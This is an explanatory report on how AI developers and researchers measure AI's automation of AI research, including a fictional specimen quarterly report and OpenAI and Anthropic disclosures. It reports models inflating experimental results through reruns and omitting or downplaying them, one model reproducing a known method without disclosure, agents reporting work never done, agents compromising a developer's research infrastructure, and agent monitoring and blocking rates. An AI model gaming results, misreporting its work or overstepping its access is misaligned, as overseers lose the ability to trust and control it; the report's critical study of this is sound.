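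If one company counts debugging as research and another counts it as maintenance, their figures will not be comparable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is working on shared practice. Its November 2026 primer covers what evidence would help governments and the public track AI research automation, and what developers could do about it. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it hoped to develop best practice with industry rather than mandate requirements, and that this practice could later inform formal standards.

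Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) could provide a common vocabulary. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each, and economists use it to study automation. Its task descriptions are too broad for AI research. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything an AI engineer does.

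Epoch AI therefore compiled more than sixty tasks of its own and grouped them into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The run phase, for example, covers monitoring training runs and tests, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to users stable, with several tasks under each. The researchers split a task if AI seemed likely to automate its two halves at very different times. They also tried to separate tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

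Researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas. A single average of automation across all research would hide that difference.

Each task gets a grade for its automation level (AL), from AL0 to AL5. The last column gives invented examples for one task, watching a training run and fixing whatever goes wrong.

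| Level | What AI does | The same job at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | An engineer watches the graphs and restarts the run by hand. |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar error message. |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs, and the engineer finds and fixes the fault. |
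| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction | AI traces the fault and tests a repair that the engineer has chosen. |
| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request | AI watches the run, finds the fault and prepares a repair, which the engineer approves. |
| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going for weeks, with no engineer on call. |

A developer could report how many tasks had reached AL4 or AL5. This is better than an average grade, because an average of 3 could mean that every task is at AL3, or that half are at AL1 and half at AL5. But a company could raise the count by grading generously or by splitting one automated task into three. The count also gives every task the same weight, although AI might never need to do some of them. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need a memo summarising results if they can share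 the results with each other another way.

Epoch AI's grades are subjective, and the researchers asked for corrections to the list. Developers' staff could probably grade the tasks more accurately because they see the work, but they would also have more reason to skew the grades. A sensible compromise would be to have every company grade the same public task list and have outsiders check a sample of the grades.

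### A specimen quarterly report

None of these proposals includes a completed form. A short one could combine the more informative measures as follows.

*Specimen only. Company X and its models are fictional, and every figure is invented.*

| Company X: use of AI in research | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest model in research use | X-4, public | X-5, unreleased, in use since 12 July |
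| Main advantages over public models | None | Long software tasks; finding security flaws |
| Total spending on computing | $3.0bn | $4.0bn |
| Share for training | 54% | 50% |
| Share for experiments and tests | 16% | 15% |
| Share for internal inference | 10% | 20% |
| Share for customers | 20% | 15% |
| Staff and other research costs | $0.8bn | $0.8bn |
| Capital share of research spending | 75% | 81% |
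| Number of researchers | 1,200 | 1,230 |
| Researchers' time: writing code | 30% | 18% |
| Researchers' time: directing AI | 8% | 14% |
| Researchers' time: reviewing AI output | 10% | 17% |
| Researchers' time: everything else | 52% | 51% |
| Labour speedup (median staff estimate) | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Tasks at AL4 or AL5, out of 60 | 9 | 15 |
| Of these, tasks in the decide phase | 0 | 0 |
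| Training-pipeline changes reviewed by an expert | 92% | 71% |
| Serious defects in 400 sampled AI outputs | 8 | 14 |
| Subversion incidents | 3 | 7 |
| Hours worked by AI agents | 2 million | 5 million |
| Yearly fall in computing needed for a fixed score | 60% | 61% |

The most important change is probably in internal inference, which doubled as a share of computing and rose from $300 million to $800 million. Spending on computing for customers stayed at $600 million, so the company did not simply move idle chips from customers to staff. Internal inference accounts for half of the extra $1 billion that the company spent on research computing, so larger training runs explain only part of the rise in capital share.

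Researchers also spent much less time writing code and more time directing and reviewing AI, and six more tasks reached AL4 or AL5. Together with the arrival of X-5 in July, these changes are good evidence that Company X handed more of its research over to AI. The staff estimate of labour speedup is consistent with this but adds little, because the staff had just received a new tool.

The share of pipeline changes that an expert reviewed fell by 21 percentage points, and a regulator should ask why. Serious defects rose from 8 to 14 in samples of 400, but that increase could easily be chance. The number of subversion incidents more than doubled, but the rate per million hours of agent work went from 1.5 to 1.4. There is therefore no sign that the agents behaved worse, though weaker review could have let some incidents go unnoticed.

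No task in the decide phase had reached AL4, so people still chose what to work on, and making those choices may have been the main bottleneck. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. In a later report, an increase from zero to two in this row might matter more than the increase from 9 to 15 in the row above.

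If X-5 counted as a significant change, Charnock and colleagues' proposal would require a report in July. With only fixed quarterly reports, readers would first learn about the model in October, nearly three months after researchers began using it.

The report shows no sign yet of faster progress. A 60 percent yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score means that efficiency grew 2.5-fold in a year, and a 61 percent fall means almost the same growth. Because the figure covers twelve months, it would reflect a change of pace only gradually. If efficiency began to improve twice as fast as it had over the previous year, the next four quarterly reports would show yearly falls of about 68, 75, 80 and 84 percent.

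## The sceptical view that heavy internal use says little about rapid progress

Sceptics accept that developers use their own models heavily, but doubt that this brings better models much sooner, because AI may not speed up the work that holds research back. They expect the normal pattern to be that of the fictional Company X, which handed more of its research to AI during a quarter in which its models improved no faster than before.

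### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. His reasoning applies to any job with several steps, and people now write it as a formula:

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on the steps that get faster, and s is how many times faster they get. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

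If AI makes half of a 100-day research project ten times faster, that half takes 5 days instead of 50. The other half still takes 50 days, so the project takes 55 days and runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would take 50 days, so the total speedup can't exceed 2 times.

| Share of work sped up (p) | Total speedup if that share is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
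|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If the AI agents that do half of a company's research work go from ten times to a hundred times human speed, the company's AI use could rise sharply while its research as a whole gets only about 9 percent faster.

It is also easy to overestimate p, which is a share of researchers' time before AI, not of their output. If coding used to take 30 percent of their time and AI now writes 90 percent of the code, p is about 27 percent, and the total gain can't exceed a factor of 1.4.

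Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the law to commercial aviation. AI can help design better wings, but manufacturers still have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators, and airlines still have to replace their fleets. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of this work, which would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times even with perfect AI. AI research should have a higher p than aviation, since nearly all of it happens on computers.

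### What may stay slow in AI research

Computing power is the most commonly suggested bottleneck. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each copy as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. That would give the company 900 times as much thinking. The interviews still suggested that computing power would be a likely bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of it.

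Scarce computing power also makes the choice of experiments more important. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, it makes sense for a company to run no copies of it, because the company already has more ideas than it can test and every experiment on a mediocre idea takes chips from a better one. On this view, AI has a limited effect on research until it can predict better than the best human researchers which experiments will work. The argument is about generating ideas, so it gives no reason to avoid using agents for coding or debugging.

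Long training runs take time whether people or AI plan them. Suppose a company needs six months to produce each new model, and the main training run takes two of those months. If AI did everything else instantly, the company could produce models three times as fast, but no faster unless it also shortened the run.

### Replies to the bottleneck argument

One reply is that p can grow. The researchers Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 all expected automation to stay focused on engineering for the next five years. Two years later, AI systems were already proposing and testing their own ideas in some projects.

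The same increase in p adds more to the total speedup as p approaches 100 percent. With AI a hundred times as fast as people, raising p from 50 to 80 percent takes the total speedup from 2 to 4.8, while raising it from 80 to 95 percent takes it from 4.8 to 16.8. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then large ones within a few months. The modest gains that sceptics point to are what both sides would expect at this stage.

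Developers can also get more out of the computing power they have. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup from the change of model alone. A faster script frees chips for other experiments, so this kind of engineering slightly eases the computing bottleneck. However, the task had a clear numerical score, and the result may not apply to research without one.

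A deeper objection is that Amdahl's law assumes a project needs its steps in fixed proportions. Researchers can often substitute one step for another, for example by thinking harder about their experiments so that they can run fewer. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion, includes a defence of the bottleneck argument but also a concession that excellent choices of experiment could partly make up for slow execution.

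Economists describe this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers shift their time to wherever it helps most, a standard formula gives

total speedup = [p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, one kind of work can't replace another at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. The table shows how raising σ changes the earlier example, in which AI makes half of the work ten times faster.

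| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Total speedup | Upper limit as AI gets faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | None |
| 2 | 5.5 | None |

(When σ is exactly 1, the formula does not apply, and the speedup is s to the power p.) Much of the dispute is about the value of σ for research labour and computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that σ is probably higher in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields, and that there is a good chance computing power would slow an explosion only in its late stages. The economists' estimates come from industries quite unlike AI research, so neither side can rely on them much.

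*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an AI company with far fewer researchers than today's, all of them much slower. It argues that anyone who thinks this would badly slow the company's progress should also expect a large gain from moving the other way, to 200,000 AI researchers who match the best human and work 50 times as fast. Its best guess is a speedup of around 20 times. A sceptic can answer that extra labour has diminishing returns, so losing researchers may hurt much more than adding them helps.

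The guess also partly supports the sceptics, because it puts the gain at only twentyfold even though those AI researchers would do the work of ten million people. Both sides accept that bottlenecks would absorb most of the extra labour, but a twentyfold speedup would still overwhelm any government that had planned for a twofold one.

### InnovationEval and the invention of new methods

Much of this argument depends on whether AI can take over the inventive part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can independently discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

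Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (GPUs are the kind of chip used to train AI models), without internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to come up with a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. It had to generate the ideas, write the code, run and analyse the experiments, and repeat this until it succeeded or gave up. The researchers then compared any improvement with SDPO's.

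Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15 percent. As a hypothetical example, if the existing technique had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's technique would have scored 51.5.

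Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look better by chance, and their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. People therefore had to check everything, which in Amdahl's terms adds to the slow part of the work.

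The newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better, probably because their training data included the SDPO paper. Their results therefore don't show whether they could have come up with the idea themselves. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when given the paper's text in a separate trial. So the models struggled to implement a known idea as well as to come up with a new one.

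InnovationEval supports the sceptics. A company would log Fable 5's attempt as 3,000 GPU-hours of AI-led research, even though it produced nothing useful. But the result comes from a single technique, SDPO, which is an idea that worked. A human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing.

The public version of Fable 5 may also be weaker at this work than the models Anthropic's own staff use. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic deliberately limited the public version's abilities in frontier AI research. Outside tests of that version may therefore underestimate how much research AI can do inside the company.

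The result will also soon be out of date. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and think a year-old model would have done far worse. Later that month, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that AI had failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own job the previous February. The best models now scored 65 percent on a larger set of Epoch AI's everyday tasks, including planning research projects. The two sets of tasks differ, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how fast models are improving.

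By 11 November another model, Claude Fable 5.2, had set a record on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). To test such models fairly, Epoch AI needs a new paper that the models have not seen. That paper may be easier or harder to match than SDPO, so it will be difficult to turn successive scores into a trend.

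### Human and organisational change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. The essay announces their new research nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions.

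Their main example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and his co-authors treat this as a reason to ask whether testing could safely become faster, for example through computer simulation, rather than as proof that AI will change little.

This claim differs from the bottleneck argument about AI research, because a drug trial delays the benefits of a new model without delaying the development of its successor. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be right about medicine even if AI research sped up tenfold. But if they are right, a sharp acceleration inside a company would take longer to affect everyone else, and governments would have more time to respond.

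Some harms would not depend on institutions changing first. Bogaart and her co-authors describe a test of GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download. By studying security patches that had not yet reached users, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Organisational delay helps the attacker, because the attacks work until people install the patches. The STABL founders partly address this problem, since they want society's resilience to such risks to become central to AI policy.

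They also concede that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They want to test claims about it to get early warnings of AI's effects. But they doubt the evidence on automated research, because most tests use tasks with an easily checked answer, and they see a "growing chasm" between how AI does on those and how it does on open-ended work.

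Kapoor and Narayanan had already helped to test this in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

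Both agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, but both papers were clear rejects, one scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments, and neither changed its approach fundamentally after the first ten to fourteen hours. They finished with more than half their model credit unspent, although their own AI reviewers kept recommending rejection. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, except that the agent spent its credit too fast, in just over two days.

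Before seeing the results, nine of the eleven team members who answered a question about engineering predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. They were wrong, which is a reason not to assume that the remaining failures will last.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design. They don't think these biases explain why the papers were so poor.

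Evidence from other sciences also supports the sceptical view. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested nine frontier agents, each of which wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions that scientists at US national laboratories had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent reported work it had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records.

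Kirgis and colleagues raise the best reply themselves. AI research may speed up even without agents that can do open-ended work, because much of that research might consist of improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier research is like this.

### What a sceptic could still want reported

A sceptic would learn little from a figure on total AI use, which could rise tenfold without making much difference to progress. A breakdown by task would be more informative. Epoch AI suggests using its task list to measure how much AI helps on each task, and to sort a company's usage logs by purpose, such as writing experiment code or deciding which experiment to run next. OpenAI's figures vary widely between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents there finished 46 percent of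 two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for running models.

Outsiders could combine such figures with the time each step used to take and apply Amdahl's law themselves. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step in a 100-day project | Days before AI | Times faster with AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | 40 | 10 | 4 |
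| Running and checking experiments | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Choosing what to try and judging results | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Waiting for chips and training runs | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 2.0 | 49 |

If coding became a hundred times faster than before AI, instead of ten times, the total speedup would rise from 2.0 to 2.2. If choosing and judging became twice as fast, it would rise to 2.4. Total AI use would probably reflect the improvement in coding much more strongly, even though the improvement in choosing and judging would add more to the total speedup. A sceptic should therefore want companies to report which steps are slowest and whether that is changing.

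Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to a conference and announce only the ones that get in. A company could describe its agents' discoveries just as selectively. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page system card did not mention this. To judge such a claim, readers would need to know how many similar projects failed, what they cost and how often people stepped in. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the same research project as the study by Kirgis and colleagues, recommends that evaluators document human interventions, release logs and report costs. Companies could report interventions and costs for their internal research without publishing the logs.

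Developers could also run tests like InnovationEval on the models their staff use, and publish the scores. They have plenty of unpublished research to base questions on, and they wouldn't need to reveal the answers. Sceptics would find good results on open-ended work much harder to dismiss than a rise in agent hours.

Epoch AI warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. A list of tasks based on people's current work would miss such progress, so a sceptic would also want a measure of results, such as compute efficiency.

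## What OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both voluntarily published figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic (2025) began in December 2025 with a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, 53 interviews, and data on their use of Claude. In 2026 both companies published figures drawn mostly from their own work records. Some of these figures break the work down by type, as sceptics want.

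### Code and research decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80 percent figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Still, counting lines gives a routine edit the same weight as a change to how the next model learns.

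Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a piece of research. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back. It then showed several Claude models the work up to that moment and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

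Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher at 51 percent of the 129 moments, or about 66. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so at 64 percent, or about 83. The increase is probably more than chance.

The 64 percent comes only from moments at which Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If a tenth of a researcher's decisions were like the first set and the rest like the second, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24 percent of the time, and if half were like the first set, 42 percent. Anthropic did not estimate the real proportion.

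The judge may also have been biased by seeing the outcome. The researcher's step had led to trouble, but nobody had tried Claude's step, which might have led to trouble too. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than either score, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

Claude did far better when Anthropic fixed the goal in advance. The company tests each new model on making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

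Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model acting as judge counted a session as successful if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Part of the increase may have come from staff learning which tasks were worth giving it.

### Agent time and spending at OpenAI

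OpenAI's main disclosure was *Research acceleration*, which it published on 6 September 2026. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June the ratio was below one, so it more than tripled in about two and a half months.

As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, which is possible because one person can run several agents at once. The count includes subagents, which are agents started by other agents. The agents did not necessarily do three times as much research as the people, because a slow agent adds more hours than a fast one doing the same job.

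OpenAI defined both sides of the ratio broadly. Its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its records cover most but not all use of coding agents.

It also reported that the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of computing a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures are based on the API prices OpenAI charges outside developers to run its models, so the company's own costs may be lower. Over 250 working days, the daily figures add up to about $150,000 and $1.75 million per person.

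The gap between the two figures shows that a minority of researchers account for much of the use. In a group of 100 people with this pattern, the ten heaviest users would together use at least $70,000 a day, and the fifty lightest at most about $30,000. A typical researcher therefore probably uses well under the average of 3.1 agent-workdays.

To find out what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

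That small fraction is only weak evidence that people still do the planning. Twenty words of advice to cancel a training run might matter more than ten thousand lines of code. To show who makes such decisions, a developer would need to record them, as Chan and colleagues propose.

Staff also asked each other for help less often. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025.

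OpenAI then used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents' sessions succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups. But over the previous six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

These success rates leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Agents tend to do best on work with a clear right answer, so the rates may be higher than they would be across all research.

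Based on its measurements, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI set both goals and judged for itself that it had met the first.

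### How OpenAI's computing power moved between models

OpenAI also published data on what happened when it restricted one of its strongest models, Astra. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Most of the Astra experiments that ran during the pause tested new safety and security measures.

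On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI allowed work on it only in more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decrease.

OpenAI did not give the totals in words, but the percentages imply their relative sizes. The table sets Astra's original allocation at 100.

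| GPUs for reinforcement learning | Before the restriction | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | about 293 | about 343 |
| Total | about 393 | about 384 |

Total use therefore fell by only about 2 percent. A report meant as an early warning should include both the total and the figure for Astra, because the total doesn't show the restriction, and readers who saw only the Astra figure would think that training had slowed sharply.

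OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with researchers finding other uses for the chips. The figures can't show how much the restriction slowed progress. An experiment on a weaker model may teach researchers less than the one it replaced, even if it uses as many GPUs.

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Eleven days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measurements: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Anthropic would publish these measurements regularly.

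For the first measurement, Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation levels. In August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leads" is AL4, the level just below full autonomy. Claude "collaborated" on or "led" more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the method:

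1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks in model development from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

Claude therefore did most of the rating of its own role. This has practical advantages, since few companies would pay experts to study 15,000 tasks, and one model may apply a definition more consistently than dozens of managers would. But Claude might overrate AI's contribution, and a second Claude could share the first one's mistakes. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 glossed over reruns that had inflated its results. If the records include agents' own accounts of their work, an evaluator that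 trusts those accounts could give too high a grade.

The change may also have been more gradual than the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent suggests. Suppose AI's contribution to a type of task grows steadily from 60 to 75 percent, and the evaluator says AI "leads" once its contribution reaches 70 percent. None of that work counts toward the index until AI reaches 70 percent, and then all of it does. If many types of task reach that threshold within a few months, the index jumps even though AI's contribution to each has grown gradually. Publishing the share at every level each time the index is reported would make this easier to see.

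Drawing the list from July's records could also distort the comparison with February. The list would miss any kind of work that had disappeared between the two months, including chores that AI had taken over so completely that nobody wrote about them any more.

### Oversight and computing power at Anthropic

Anthropic uses one system to check its agents' actions before they happen and another to review them afterwards. In August the first system examined more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. The second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most urgent to people.

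People thus review about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. This may be enough if the automatic ranking puts the worst cases first, but the figures don't show whether it does. A low rate of blocked actions is also hard to interpret, because both well-behaved agents and a poor monitor would produce one. Staged attacks on the monitor, like those Chan and colleagues include in their list of metrics, would help show which is the cause.

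For the third measurement, Anthropic compared the computing power used for AI research with that used for safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. It warns that the safety share doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. A team of fifty people studying how a model reasons might use fewer chips than one engineer's training run. The share could also fall in a week when a large training run started, even if no one left the safety teams, so one week's figure is weak evidence of the company's priorities.

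### Why the two companies' figures are not comparable

The closest match to OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays appeared a month later in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reported that interactive AI agents' hours outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1 in August. The table compares the companies' main figures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
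| Agent hours per human hour | 3.1 in mid-August | 6 in August |
| People included | Research organisation | Employees across the company |
| Agents included | Most use of coding agents, with subagents | Interactive agents |
| AI's independence | Success and human interventions, by length of task | Share of research work at each automation level |
| Types of work | Tokens, sorted by Epoch AI's task list | Tasks, sorted by Anthropic's own list |
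| Judge of AI's work | An AI classifier | Claude |
| Computing power | GPUs for reinforcement learning, by model | AI research compared with safety research |

The two ratios do not show that Anthropic uses agents twice as heavily as OpenAI. Anthropic's ratio covers sales and legal staff as well as researchers, and researchers may use agents more or less than their colleagues do. It also covers only interactive agents, so adding any others would raise it. The comparison also depends on the length of the working day. If OpenAI assumed eight hours and its researchers worked ten, its ratio per hour worked would be about 2.5.

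OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, because the first measures how long agents run and the second measures how much of the research AI leads. A company whose agents watch training runs around the clock while people do nearly everything else might report five agent-workdays per human workday but have AI leading only 5 percent of its research. Another company's agents might finish most jobs in minutes, giving it half an agent-workday per human workday and AI leading 40 percent. The second company would have automated more of its research, although its agents run for a tenth as long per human workday.

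The success rates differ in a similar way, because OpenAI's cover the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while Anthropic's index is meant to cover all of its model development work, including tasks that people kept for themselves. A company could have a high success rate on delegated tasks because its staff delegated only easy work.

A better comparison is possible because both companies have used parts of Epoch AI's framework. OpenAI used the framework's task list without its automation levels, and Anthropic used the levels with a different task list. If both companies graded the same list in the same month, and their evaluators applied the grades in the same way, the results would show where the companies differed.

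The two companies have since published one measurement of the same kind. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the trend in its models' pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic followed on 4 December with its own curve, in an article by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining:

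loss = −(1/N) × [ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10.

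Loss measures the quality of the models, so unlike agent hours, it could show faster progress directly. But it doesn't show whether AI or people caused the progress. As Kaplan notes, it also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two companies' losses are comparable only if both use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide it into tokens. Within one company, a change in the slope of the loss curve would be informative even without a common test.

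### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

How other frontier developers use AI in their own research is less clear, because the public depends on voluntary releases, which Toner and colleagues found patchy. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", but his prediction does not show what AI does at the company now.

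Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers may also have published such information in system cards, technical papers or statements to investors, where it attracts less attention than OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. But nobody can detect an acceleration at one company from figures about two others.

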